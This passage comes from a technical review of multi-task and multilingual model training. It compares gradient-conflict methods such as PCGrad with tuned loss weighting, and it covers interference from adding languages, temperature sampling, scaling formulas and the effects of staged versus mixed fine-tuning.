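The translation is closest, as required, only if the language lists are similar enough, but the lists must also be different enough to tell apart. The number of lists that can meet both conditions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the dimensions needed grow only logarithmically with the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. The theorem also rules out slower growth, because 7,000 versions of "dog" must still be 7,000 separate points.

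This fits with Khan's result. If all languages share the same concepts, the only extra information is which language a text is in, and specifying one of 7,000 languages takes about 13 bits.

The theorem takes the shared concepts as given and does not count the parameters a model needs to learn each language's vocabulary and grammar, or to store facts. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that concepts specific to one language would need additional dimensions. The theorem also proves that a good arrangement exists, but not that training will find it.

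In practice, their small four-layer models, trained on up to 100 languages, often fell short. The experiments varied whether the total amount of training text was fixed or grew with the number of languages, whether the languages had equal or realistic shares, and whether the scores covered all languages or a fixed ten. In four of the eight combinations, every measure of embedding quality got worse as the number of languages grew. The other four generally kept plenty of training text for the languages being scored. That points to data dilution rather than a shortage of dimensions, at least in models this small.

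### From more tasks to less robustness

These results suggest an argument that more tasks require more features, which overlap more and so make a model less robust. Each step is plausible, but none of these studies tested any of them in a large language model.

The number of features a new task adds depends on what it shares with the existing tasks. A new language might add far fewer than an unrelated skill. To find out, researchers would have to compare the features of large models trained on one task with those of matched models trained on several.

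More features don't always mean more overlap either, because a network may have spare dimensions or drop some features. When Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that sorted or reversed sequences, the estimated number of features never rose above the number of dimensions, and performance collapsed when the dimensions were reduced further. They suspect that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so sharing dimensions would cause too much interference. But in an early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, they estimated many more features than neurons. Superposition is therefore probably normal in language models, but a measurement on one model cannot show how much of it comes from having many tasks.

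The claim that overlap lowers robustness is the best supported step in the argument, but the evidence comes only from toy models and image classifiers. Testing it in a large language model would require changing the overlap while keeping the model's size, data and skills the same, which Gorton and Lewis could not do even for ResNet18.

Even if all three steps hold, they lead to worse performance on inputs chosen to cause errors, which is different from unreliability in everyday use. Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic networks classified more than 95% of ordinary inputs correctly but were still easy to mislead. A jointly trained model with this weakness could match its single-task baselines on every ordinary benchmark.

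## Controlled experiments: do methods that correct gradient conflict help?

PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient, is one of several training methods meant to stop tasks from interfering with each other. Yu and colleagues reported large gains from it in 2020. In later experiments with better-tuned baselines, plain training on a weighted sum of the losses usually did as well and took much less compute. The evidence is less settled for RL in robot control, where the original gains were largest.

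### The original gains

The most striking results came from Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer. A single model trained with PCGrad learned every task in a set of ten and about 70% of the full 50. Two conventionally trained joint models learned fewer than half the tasks in each set. Yu and colleagues put the improvement at more than 30 percentage points. Separate models for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more training samples for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the 50. Ordinary joint training therefore caused severe negative transfer, which PCGrad seemed to remove.

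The gains on images were smaller. On a set of 20 image-classification tasks, adding PCGrad to a network that sends different tasks through different layers raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) reported that its method outperformed PCGrad on Meta-World. A faster version of the method, which used only 4 tasks per step on the 10-task benchmark and 8 on the 50-task benchmark, ran two to five times as fast as PCGrad.

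### Translation: five methods against plain weighting

Xin and colleagues asked whether these methods reach trade-offs that plain weighting cannot. They trained models to translate from English into French and one other language. French had 41 million training examples, Chinese 26 million, German 4.5 million and Romanian 0.6 million. They used models with only 120 million parameters so that there would be strong interference for the methods to fix.

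To trace the front for plain weighting, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates at each share, which took 54 models per language pair. They compared these with five special methods, using the same batch size and number of training steps:

- PCGrad;
- MGDA, which looks for a step that lowers every task's loss;
- GradNorm, which adjusts the task weights so that the tasks learn at similar rates;
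- IMTL, which chooses a step with the same cosine similarity to every task's gradient;
- random loss weighting, which draws new task weights at random at each step.

When the second language was Chinese or German, all five methods reached the same trade-off front as plain weighting. When it was Romanian, they fell short of that front on test data. They stayed close to equal weights and did markedly worse than the best models, which used a sampling ratio of about 30:70.

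This is partly because PCGrad's step is always a weighted sum of the original gradients. In the earlier example, its step of (1.5, 2.5) is 4/3 of A's gradient plus 5/2 of B's. Ordinary training would move in the same direction with weights of 35% on A and 65% on B. PCGrad could still do something that fixed weights cannot if its weights changed a lot during training, but Xin and colleagues tracked the weights for PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and IMTL and found that they barely changed in most runs.

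The special methods were also slow, because many of them need a separate gradient for each task, which cut training from about 12 steps a second to 5. Xin and colleagues spent the same compute on a network four times as deep, with 187 million parameters, and trained it with plain weighting at 5.5 steps a second. It outperformed the smaller network at every trade-off. A larger model takes more compute to run after training, while PCGrad adds none at that stage. But the result suggests that the smaller network lacked capacity for these languages, which changing the gradients does not add.

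In this experiment, the methods that correct gradient conflict did not reduce interference any more than well-chosen task weights did. But the experiment compared joint models only with each other, so a model on the Pareto front could still be worse at French than a French-only model.

### How weak baselines can create a gain

Xin and colleagues blame poor tuning for many of the published gains. In their simulation, trying only a few learning rates could change results far more than the random seed did, so a new method can beat its baseline across several seeds just because its learning rate happened to suit it better.

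The comparisons had become unreliable, as shown by results on CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs with 40 attributes to classify. Published error rates ranged from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad and from 8.71% to 9.99% for plain weighting. In Xin and colleagues' own runs, PCGrad had a test error of 9.35% and plain weighting had 9.23%.

Some of the spread may come from whether papers report validation or test results. Researchers normally use a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, then report results on a separate test set. Xin and colleagues' error rates were about half a point lower on the validation set than on the test set, at 8.89% and 8.73%. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) point out in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that several earlier papers, including the one that introduced PCGrad, reported validation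 results. PCGrad's published advantage over MGDA on CelebA was 0.26 points, which is smaller than the gap between Xin and colleagues' validation and test results.

The ranking also depends on how much each task counts. In the French–Chinese experiment, MGDA beat PCGrad and GradNorm when French made up 90% of the score, but lost to both when the languages counted equally. A well-chosen sampling ratio did at least as well as any of the three methods at every weighting.

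### Is the benefit really regularization?

Kurin and colleagues went further and added up the losses without tuning the task weights. They also used standard forms of regularization (measures against overfitting the training data), such as stopping early, penalizing large parameters and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. No special method consistently beat this baseline on three image benchmarks or on Meta-World. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the baseline per pass through the data, because it computed 40 separate gradients at each step.

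Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods helped in earlier studies because they also act as regularizers. When they removed the standard regularization on CelebA, the special methods delayed overfitting compared with plain training, much as a penalty on large parameters does. Plain training and most of the special methods quickly brought the training loss close to its minimum, so conflict was not stopping the network from learning the training data.

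They propose two ways PCGrad might reduce overfitting. It corrects gradients in a random order, which makes the task weights fluctuate, and this kind of noise often reduces overfitting. It can also stall where two gradients are exactly opposed, which could act like stopping training early.

Xin and colleagues partly disagree with this. They argue that the special methods end up at different points on the same trade-off curve, usually away from the point that equal weights would reach. Their clearest disagreement with Kurin and colleagues is over CityScapes, a set of street images with two tasks, labelling each pixel and estimating depth. The labelling loss is about ten times as large as the depth loss, yet Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights matched the special methods. Xin and colleagues found that balancing the two tasks was crucial, and most of their best models gave labelling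 less than 20% of the weight.

Differences in scoring may explain some of this. Kurin and colleagues could choose a different stopping point for each measure, so their best labelling score and best depth score may come from different models. For each result, Xin and colleagues scored a single model on both tasks, which is closer to what a developer would deploy.

Later evidence also counts against regularization as a full explanation. Mueller and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and GradNorm with plain training and found that these methods left some tasks with a higher training loss, as if training had stopped early. But those tasks were not reliably the ones that improved. In one set of image tasks, PCGrad significantly changed the accuracy of four, and all four had a higher training loss, whether their accuracy rose or fell. Kurin and colleagues had offered regularization only as a partial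 explanation.

### Is conflict the right thing to correct?

In *Recon*, Shi and colleagues measured how often gradients conflicted when a network had to identify both a handwritten digit and an item of clothing in each image. Under ordinary joint training, the gradients conflicted in about 44% of measurements, but nearly all of these conflicts were slight. The cosine similarity was below −0.01 in 12.6% of cases and below −0.03 in 1.25%. With PCGrad, it was still below −0.01 in 12.1% of cases.

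That alone does not mean PCGrad failed, because it changes how training responds to a conflict and does not try to prevent later ones. But on both tasks it was also slightly less accurate than ordinary joint training, and both methods did worse than separate networks.

Recon instead finds the layers where the gradients conflict most and gives each task its own copy of them. In this experiment it copied just 1.4% of the shared parameters. Conflicts below −0.01 fell by 67–79%, depending on the training method, and accuracy rose closer to that of the separate networks. Copying randomly chosen layers worked less well, even though it added more parameters. Gradient conflict can therefore show where sharing does harm, even if altering the gradients does not repair that harm.

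Royer and colleagues found that conflicts became more common late in training without harming the finished model, and they question whether correcting them at every step is worthwhile. They also compared the special methods with tuned weights on DomainNet, a set of images in six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches. In a small network, average accuracy was 48.0% with tuned weights, 46.8% with equal weights and 42.8% with PCGrad. Royer and colleagues caution that the special methods were not designed for learning one task across several styles. On CelebA, where each image has labels for every task, all the methods they reported were within about 0.2 percentage points of each other.

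On DomainNet, tuned weights raised accuracy on photographs from 55.6% to 60.4% compared with equal weights, but lowered it on sketches from 46.6% to 45.0% and on infographics from 20.5% to 19.5%. The weights were chosen for the best average, so the resulting model could be less reliable for anyone who mainly uses sketches.

### Language-model pretraining

Li and colleagues found little gradient conflict in language-model pretraining. When they tried PCGrad there, it performed about as well as plain mixing, as expected. PCGrad also needs memory to store every task's gradient, which becomes impractical in a very large model with many tasks.

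Their own method, PiKE, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, instead changes the data mix during training. It periodically measures the size of each task's gradient, which indicates how much the loss could fall, and how much that gradient varies between examples. It then samples more from tasks with large gradients and less from tasks whose gradients vary widely.

A 750-million-parameter model trained on six kinds of English text averaged 47.6% on four question-answering tests when PiKE set the proportions of each kind, and 46.4% when the proportions were equal. Even in equal proportions, mixing the six kinds worked better than training on one of them alone, so there was positive transfer.

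The results across languages were more uneven. Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on English, Hindi and German. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. It also gives average accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%.

| Data mix | English perplexity | Hindi perplexity | German perplexity | Average accuracy |
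|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 11.13 | 4.45 | 9.29 | 27.5% |
| PiKE | 9.49 | 5.32 | 13.87 | 28.7% |
| Fair-PiKE | 10.14 | 4.93 | 9.49 | 28.9% |

PiKE improved English but made the model much worse at predicting German, raising its loss by 0.40 per token, probably because of data dilution rather than gradient conflict. Fair-PiKE, a version that gives more weight to tasks with high losses, avoided most of this damage, though Hindi and German were still slightly worse than with equal shares. All the accuracy scores are close to chance, so the perplexities are probably more informative. The comparison also lacks a fixed mix tuned for these three languages, which Xin and colleagues' results suggest would be the baseline to beat.

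### Robot control, tested again

The strongest remaining evidence for PCGrad comes from reinforcement learning, but later work has not fully supported the original result. Kurin and colleagues improved the plain baseline on Meta-World by storing more of the robot's past experience, penalizing large parameters and putting the rewards from different tasks on a similar scale. Plain training then matched PCGrad on the ten tasks. On all 50, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. One plain run took about 15 hours, while a PCGrad run took more than a week.

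McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that Meta-World's reward functions had changed without clear documentation, so researchers had been comparing results from different versions of the benchmark. In one task, the highest reward for each time step was about 1,200 in the old version and 10 in the new one. With the old rewards, they measured success rates for PCGrad of 70.5% on ten tasks and 45.8% on 50, compared with published figures of 90% and 70%. They suspect that the original experiment used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

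Even so, PCGrad was one of the two best of the five methods tested on the ten tasks. It also beat the plain baseline on all 50, though by less with the new rewards, which are more similar in scale across tasks. All five methods did better with the new rewards.

These results fit a suggestion by Kurin and colleagues that PCGrad helps by evening out differences in reward between tasks. If so, rescaling the rewards would give much of the same benefit with far less computation. The results of the two re-tests still conflict on whether PCGrad has any advantage left. McLean and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper, while Kurin and colleagues worked to strengthen the plain baseline, so tuning could explain the difference.

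### The cost of finding good weights

Xin and colleagues tested only supervised learning, where each training example comes with a correct answer. They did not test RL or pretraining. The later experiments cover both, though the language models were small by current standards.

A more practical defence of the special methods is that good weights take many training runs to find. PCGrad sets its own weights in a single run, whereas Xin and colleagues trained 54 models to map the trade-off between just two languages. For the 40 attributes in CelebA, trying three weights for each would mean testing more than 10 billion billion combinations.

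But a PCGrad run is slow. In the time it took on CelebA in Kurin and colleagues' tests, a developer could have trained about 35 plain models with different task weights. PCGrad also needs a suitable learning rate, and it does not let the developer choose which tasks to favour.

The search for weights can also take less compute. Royer and colleagues found that good weights for a small network were often good for a larger one of the same type, which means much of the search can use small models. For DomainNet, they trained 12 models in parallel. Every five passes through the data, they replaced the worst quarter with copies of the best and slightly changed the copies' weights. *AutoScale* proposes a way to find the weights within a single training run.

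The special methods therefore make most sense when there are many tasks, equal weights work badly and the developer has no strong preference between tasks. Even then, their benefit is hard to predict. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) tested related methods on competing goals within a single task. The methods improved some measures over weighted-sum baselines, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers divided the goals and put them on a common scale. The same method could improve a model trained with extra goals but make the basic version worse.

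## Controlled experiments: adding languages to one model

Languages are convenient for studying joint training because predicting text is the same kind of task in every language. Researchers can keep adding languages to a model and measure the effect on the ones already there. Adding languages tends to help a language that has little text of its own, and to hurt one that has plenty if the model is small. Researchers still disagree about the size of the harm, largely because they divide the training data in different ways.

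### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" for a trade-off between transfer and dilution of the model's capacity. A language with little text gains from similar languages that have more, but each new language leaves less of a fixed-size model's capacity for the others. Past a certain point, adding languages lowers performance in every language.

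Enlarging the model helped. With more capacity, a model trained on 30 languages performed as well as one trained on seven, but a model trained on 100 languages still performed worse. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to vocabulary, because all their models had the same 150,000 tokens and each language had fewer of them when there were 100 languages. A model with few tokens for a language must split its words into short fragments, which can make the text harder to learn. Poor performance caused by a limited vocabulary can therefore be mistaken for interference between languages.

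Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, removed this problem by keeping each tested language's vocabulary the same in the single-language and joint models. They trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. For each language, they trained baselines on 1 million tokens and, where enough text existed, on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion. They then trained joint models on the same text plus up to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages, so a worse result cannot be due to having less data in the tested language.

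The study converted each joint model's performance into the amount of single-language text needed to match it. In the largest of the three model sizes, adding 1 billion tokens from similar languages helped a language with 1 million tokens as much as 22% more of its own text would have. For a language with 1 billion tokens, the same addition hurt as much as losing 63% of its text. Across all conditions, the gains reached 33% and the losses exceeded 85%. The gains were larger when the added languages had similar grammar.

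Expressing the harm as an equivalent cut in data makes it sound worse than it is. A model this small learns little from additional text once it has trained on hundreds of millions of tokens, so even a slight rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in data. Chang and colleagues suspect that the models ran out of capacity. The largest had only 45 million parameters, so the experiment could not show whether the harm would persist in models large enough to be more useful.

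### Model size matters more than the number of languages

Shaham and colleagues tested much larger models on translation between English and 15 other languages. The training data ranged from 156,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati to 52 million for Czech. They considered five factors that might determine how much a language suffers:

- the size of the model;
- the amount of data for that language;
- its share of the training examples;
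- the number of other languages;
- how similar the other languages are to it.

Similarity between languages mattered little, except when data was scarce. Shaham and colleagues trained each model to translate from English into Spanish and one other language, with 15.2 million examples for each language. French, Czech, Russian and Chinese all had much the same effect on translation into Spanish. When they cut the Spanish data to 118,000 examples, French helped more than Chinese did, provided the model was big enough.

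The number of languages also mattered little. With the total amount of non-Spanish data held fixed, dividing it among four or 14 languages instead of one slightly improved performance on Spanish when Spanish data was scarce, and made almost no difference otherwise.

The other three factors had large effects. Across four model sizes, from 11 million to 704 million parameters, the interference with Spanish described earlier disappeared as the model grew. The interference depended on the size of the model relative to the amount of Spanish data. A 44-million-parameter model with 3.8 million Spanish examples produced a similar pattern to a 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million, and both have about 12 parameters per example.

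Adding more data in other languages worsened interference in the small models but could help large ones. With 3.8 million Spanish examples, the largest model had a Spanish loss over 10% lower than its single-language baseline, even though other languages made up 97% of the training data. Part of that gain may come from a weak baseline, because a 704-million-parameter model can easily overfit so little Spanish data.

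Translation into English suffered much less. Only the 11-million-parameter model showed interference, and only when it had far more data than it could absorb. Interference is probably rarer here because the model has to learn to write only English.

### Temperature sampling

A developer with a fixed model and fixed data can still choose how often each language appears in training. The usual method is temperature sampling, which sets each language's share of the training examples with one number, the temperature T:

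Share in training ∝ (share of the available data)^(1/T)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the developer rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 keeps the natural proportions, and higher temperatures bring the languages closer to equal shares. In Shaham and colleagues' data, Czech has 332 times as many examples as Gujarati. With T = 2, training uses Czech about 18 times as often as Gujarati. With T = 5, it uses Czech only about three times as often, so each Gujarati sentence comes up roughly 100 times as often as each Czech one.

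Most earlier work on multilingual translation used a sampling temperature of 5. Shaham and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 5 on three selections of languages. Their two smaller models mostly showed a trade-off, with higher temperatures helping languages with little data and hurting those with a lot. In the two larger models, temperatures of 3 and above clearly made the results worse, and a temperature of 1 or 2 was often better than 5 for both groups of languages.

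### From 25 languages to 400

Foroutan and colleagues asked the same question about language-model pretraining. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, always using 40 billion tokens of English and dividing the other 60 billion among 25 to 400 languages. They kept the other languages in their natural proportions in one set of runs and used temperature sampling with T = 3.3 in another. The table gives the loss on English text.

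| Other languages | Natural proportions | Temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Under natural proportions, going from 25 languages to 400 had no effect on English. Under temperature sampling, the English loss rose by 0.032, which means the model gave the correct token about 3% less probability on average. Every run had the same amount of English data, so the rise did not come from training on less English.

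Foroutan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Temperature sampling draws heavily on the smallest languages, whose web text tends to be noisy. It also takes data away from large languages related to English, such as German and French, which may help the model learn English. The losses in the table do not show how much each contributes.

The English benchmark results are harder to interpret. Models scored 49–50% under natural proportions and 42–44% under temperature sampling. Within each set of runs, scores changed by no more than the margin of error, about 1.9 points, as the number of languages rose from 25 to 400. This supports the finding that the sampling method matters more than the number of languages. But the gap between the two methods was already about seven points with 25 languages, where the models had almost the same English loss, so models with similar loss can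 differ considerably in ability.

The other languages followed a similar pattern. Their average loss stayed stable under natural proportions and rose by up to about 0.1 under temperature sampling. To check for dilution, Foroutan and colleagues trained more pairs of models in which the existing languages kept all their tokens when new languages were added. Loss then rose less under temperature sampling, so dilution had caused part of the original rise.

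In the experiment with natural proportions, Foroutan and colleagues added languages from largest to smallest, up to 400, so the later ones had very little text and hardly changed the mix. The result shows that a long tail of small languages is harmless in its natural proportions, but not that a 3-billion-parameter model has room for 400 languages that each have as much text as German.

In the experiments on the share of English described earlier, most of the harm to other languages came from dilution of their training text. Reaching 60% English without cutting that text meant increasing the total from 100 billion to 225 billion tokens, which takes more than twice the compute. Even with the total fixed, the other languages' benchmark scores did not fall when English passed half of the data, although their loss got worse.

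### The order of training made no lasting difference

If languages compete, it might help to introduce them gradually. Researchers call a planned order of training data a curriculum. Foroutan and colleagues compared four schedules in 3-billion-parameter models:

- all languages from the start;
- English alone for the first quarter of training, then all languages;
- English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian for the first quarter, then all languages;
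- English alone for the first quarter, those four languages for the second, then all languages.

Each time new languages were added, the loss on the earlier ones rose temporarily. By the end, the average loss on the non-English languages was about the same under every schedule. The model did better on English under the schedules that began with it because those schedules included more English tokens.

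### Which languages help each other

*ATLAS* measured the effects of individual languages on each other, as part of a study of 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, the researchers trained one model on the target language alone and another on an equal mix of the target and a source language. They then counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to match the single-language model's loss on the target:

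Bilingual transfer score = (2 × single-language tokens − bilingual tokens) ÷ single-language tokens

The single-language model trained on 42 billion tokens. If the bilingual model catches up after 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, both models have used the same amount of target text and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is +0.5, because the source language has replaced 10.5 billion tokens of target text. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5. Data dilution cannot explain a negative score, because the bilingual model has trained on more target text than the single-language model by the time it catches up.

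Most language pairs interfered somewhat, even in models of 2 billion parameters. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that do not. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages. The scores of interfering pairs were closer to zero in larger models.

How much one language helped another did not predict how much the second helped the first (the correlation across all pairs was −0.11). French and Spanish had similar effects on each other, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Persian did not.

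The first-order rule for gradients predicts equal effects in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry on its own. The asymmetry must come from something the rule leaves out, such as differences in how much the model still has to learn about each language. Measuring the effect in tokens may also contribute, because the same change in loss can correspond to many tokens in one language and few in another.

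The correlation also depends heavily on estimates, because the researchers trained bilingual models for fewer than 100 of the pairs. For the rest, they predicted the score from how further training on one language changed a multilingual model's loss on the other. These predictions were fairly accurate on the pairs they could check.

Similarity between languages had a clearer effect here than in Shaham and colleagues' translation experiments. The *ATLAS* researchers think that languages with the same writing system benefit from sharing pieces of vocabulary. Foroutan and colleagues found that similarity mattered mainly when data was scarce. They trained models on Slavic and neighbouring languages, with English or Russian as the dominant language. English and Russian worked equally well until the dominant language took up more than half of the data. Beyond that, the smaller languages had little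 text left, and Russian helped them slightly more than English did. A combination of English and Russian worked best.

### What it costs to add languages

*ATLAS* also provides a formula for the loss on each language when a model with N parameters trains on K languages, with D tokens of each:

Loss = floor + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^(−0.04) ÷ D^β

The floor is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to the results. The exponent of 0.11 means the loss due to limited model size grows as languages are added. The exponent of −0.04 means the loss due to limited data shrinks slightly, because training on one language helps with others.

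Suppose a developer wants to cover four times as many languages without making any of them worse:

1. The capacity term grows by a factor of 4^0.11 = 1.16. To cancel this, the model needs 1.4 times as many parameters.
2. The data term shrinks by a factor of 4^(−0.04) = 0.95. Each language can therefore manage with about 32% less text.
3. Four times as many languages, each with 68.5% of the original text, need 2.74 times as many tokens in total.
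4. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.84.

Training four separate models of the original size, each on its own set of languages, would take four times the compute. The joint model takes only 4% less than that, a difference too small to rely on because it comes from a fitted formula. Training the languages together therefore saves almost no compute at equal quality.

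It does save storage and training text. The developer stores 1.4 times the original number of parameters instead of four times as many. Each language also needs less text, which matters little for English but a lot for a language with no more text to train on. But every request goes through a model 1.4 times as large, so each answer takes more compute.

In another experiment, *ATLAS* compared models trained on one language from scratch with models first trained on about 400 languages and then on that language alone. At 2 billion parameters, the multilingual models were better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The comparison leaves out the original multilingual training, so it applies to a developer who can get a multilingual model for free.

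### Why the large studies seem to disagree

According to *ATLAS*, the number of languages affects the loss more than model size or the amount of data does. In Foroutan and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of languages from 25 to 400 made no difference to performance in English. The two results are compatible because the experiments held different things fixed.

*ATLAS* compared joint models with single-language baselines and gave every language an equal share of the training data. In one comparison, the total was fixed at 25 billion tokens, so with 50 languages each had only half a billion. Much of the rise in loss therefore came from each language having less data, which the paper's formula separates from the effect of limited model capacity. Foroutan and colleagues always used 40 billion tokens of English. Their smallest mix already included 25 other languages, so their results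 do not show how much performance is lost in going from English alone to that mix.

Equal shares also make each new language as demanding as the old ones. The *ATLAS* formula comes from equal mixes of at most 50 languages. Extrapolated from 25 languages to 400, it predicts a 36% increase in the capacity term, but 400 languages in their natural proportions strain a model much less than 400 in equal shares.

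Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, trained models on 1, 12, 50 and 200 languages and compared them at the same number of tokens per language. Going from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss on the original 12 by an average of 0.080 in ordinary models with 93 to 590 million parameters. Adding languages therefore does some harm even when each language keeps the same amount of data, at least in models this small.

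In the largest models, training on 200 languages at first gave a lower loss on the original 12 than training on those 12 alone, but later in training it gave a higher one. Other languages seem to help most before a model has seen much text in the language it is learning. *ATLAS* found the same pattern, with models trained from scratch overtaking the multilingual ones.

Dag and colleagues also tested whether more capacity would reduce the harm. They used mixtures of experts, networks in which a learned router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. This adds parameters with little extra computation per token. With 32 experts, the average penalty fell from 0.080 to 0.0135. When they repeated the comparison at one model size with three random seeds, the penalty fell by 66–84%, so the experts clearly reduced it, though by an uncertain amount.

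They then estimated what it would cost to go from 50 languages to 200 with a 32-expert model. The answer depends on what the developer wants to preserve:

| Goal for the original 50 languages | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| The same number of tokens for each language | 1.75 times |
| The same average loss | 1.92 times |
| No language worse than before | 2.32 times |

This also quadruples the number of languages, but it requires far less than the 3.84-fold increase in *ATLAS*. Sampling explains much of the difference. The 150 new languages had less text, and temperature sampling gave them smaller shares than the original 50. Keeping the original languages' data intact therefore took only 1.75 times as many tokens, instead of the four times that equal shares would have required. The 32 experts probably also gave the model capacity for the new languages.

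With 1.92 times the compute, the average loss returned to its old level, but 32 of the 50 original languages still had higher loss than before. A developer who looked only at the average would think adding languages had done no harm. Loss also doesn't measure whether the model still behaves safely in each of those languages, for example by refusing harmful requests.

### When more data does not help, and when a larger model does

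Two studies from 2026 found clear harm in small models even though each language kept its own training data. One is Rahbar's test of a tiny spelling-correction model, described earlier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than leaving the text alone, English scored 0.384 when trained alone and 0.088 when trained with eleven other languages. Of the ten languages on which the model was useful at all, nine scored lower when trained with the other eleven than when trained alone.

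Rahbar concludes that adding data does not undo the loss. But every run had the same limit on training steps, which allowed up to 58 passes through the English data alone and only about seven through the data for all twelve languages. A twelve-language run with a proportionately higher limit would show how much of the loss came from too little training.

In Spanish and Italian, by contrast, the model did the least damage when it trained with many other languages, though it introduced more errors than it fixed in both. These two languages had the fewest examples of words that needed correcting, about 550 in Spanish and 920 in Italian. So even in a model this small, training with other languages seems to help when a language has very little data of its own.

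Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount of training more carefully in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*. Pixel language models read text as an image, so they have no vocabulary to divide among languages. Kesen and colleagues trained models of 86 million parameters on 4, 8 and 16 languages. They increased the batch size in proportion to the number of languages, so each language had the same data and the same number of passes in every model.

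Performance in the four original languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian) was lower on all five benchmarks when the training data covered 16 languages instead of only those four. Neither dilution nor a crowded vocabulary can explain this, which leaves capacity competition, gradient conflict or poor tuning. Each model was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

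A model of 307 million parameters trained on all 16 languages recovered the losses and beat the smaller four-language model on every benchmark. On a set of English tests, an English-only model scored 78.7, the small 16-language model 73.3 and the large one 79.6. The gap between the first two scores overstates the interference, because the English-only model had trained on four times as much English.

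The large model may still have had interference despite its success. Kesen and colleagues did not train a large model on four languages or on English alone, and such a model might have done better still. As with Standley and colleagues' image networks, the result depends on the size of the baseline. Shaham and colleagues' translation experiment is stronger evidence on this point, because they enlarged the baseline too.

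Kesen and colleagues also found that, in the final layer of the small models, the representations of sentences with the same meaning in different languages became less alike as the number of languages grew. This may be a failure of training, since Bafna and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions needed to keep translations close together can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of languages.

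Model size also seems to matter after pretraining. *English is Not All You Need* found only one clear case of harm from adding languages at that stage. A model with 600 million parameters got better at calling software tools as the number of languages rose to four or five, then got slightly worse as more were added. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters kept their gains, and even the smallest model showed no such decline on mathematics. The added data consisted of translations, so the languages shared most of their content, and a model might not cope as well with tasks that have less in common.

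## Controlled experiments: fine-tuning language models on several domains

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a language model on domains such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Mixed training draws each batch from all the domains, while staged training finishes one domain before starting the next. Staged training can also cause forgetting, where the model gets worse at domains it learned earlier. If a training step makes the model worse at mathematics during mixed training, the loss rises on the next mathematics examples and later steps can correct the problem, but staged training has no mathematics examples left to correct it once that stage ends. A model that does badly after staged training might therefore have done well on all the domains if it had learned them together.

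Experiments from 2026 show that staged SFT does a lot of harm. For RL, results range from clear losses to small gains compared with specialists, which are models trained further on one domain.

### Staged SFT and staged RL

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried both schedules with both kinds of training. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The stages covered mathematics, science, coding and logic puzzles, in that order. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column averages the relative changes from the starting model.

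| Training | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Logic | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 15.0 | 31.0 | |
| Mixed SFT | 84.6 | 38.9 | 16.0 | 34.0 | +7.4% |
| Staged SFT | 78.2 | 31.1 | 14.3 | 9.0 | −23.1% |
| Mixed RL | 85.2 | 43.2 | 15.7 | 37.0 | +12.6% |
| Staged RL | 86.6 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 43.0 | +24.9% |

Most of the decline under staged SFT comes from logic, where the score fell from 31 to 9, a relative drop of 71%. The other three domains fell by 7% on average.

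The earlier stages probably damaged the logic skills, and the logic stage did not repair them. Logic came last, so later training cannot have overwritten those skills. SFT on logic alone raised the logic score to 35, whereas SFT on mathematics alone lowered it to 15 and on science alone to 10.

When Zhu and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, the harm was more widespread. Staged SFT left the model 11–32% below its starting score on each of six benchmarks. But mixed SFT beat single-task SFT on five of the six, while mixed RL did worse than single-task RL on five of the six. So SFT was much worse than RL at keeping old skills while learning new ones, but no worse at combining domains in a mixed run.

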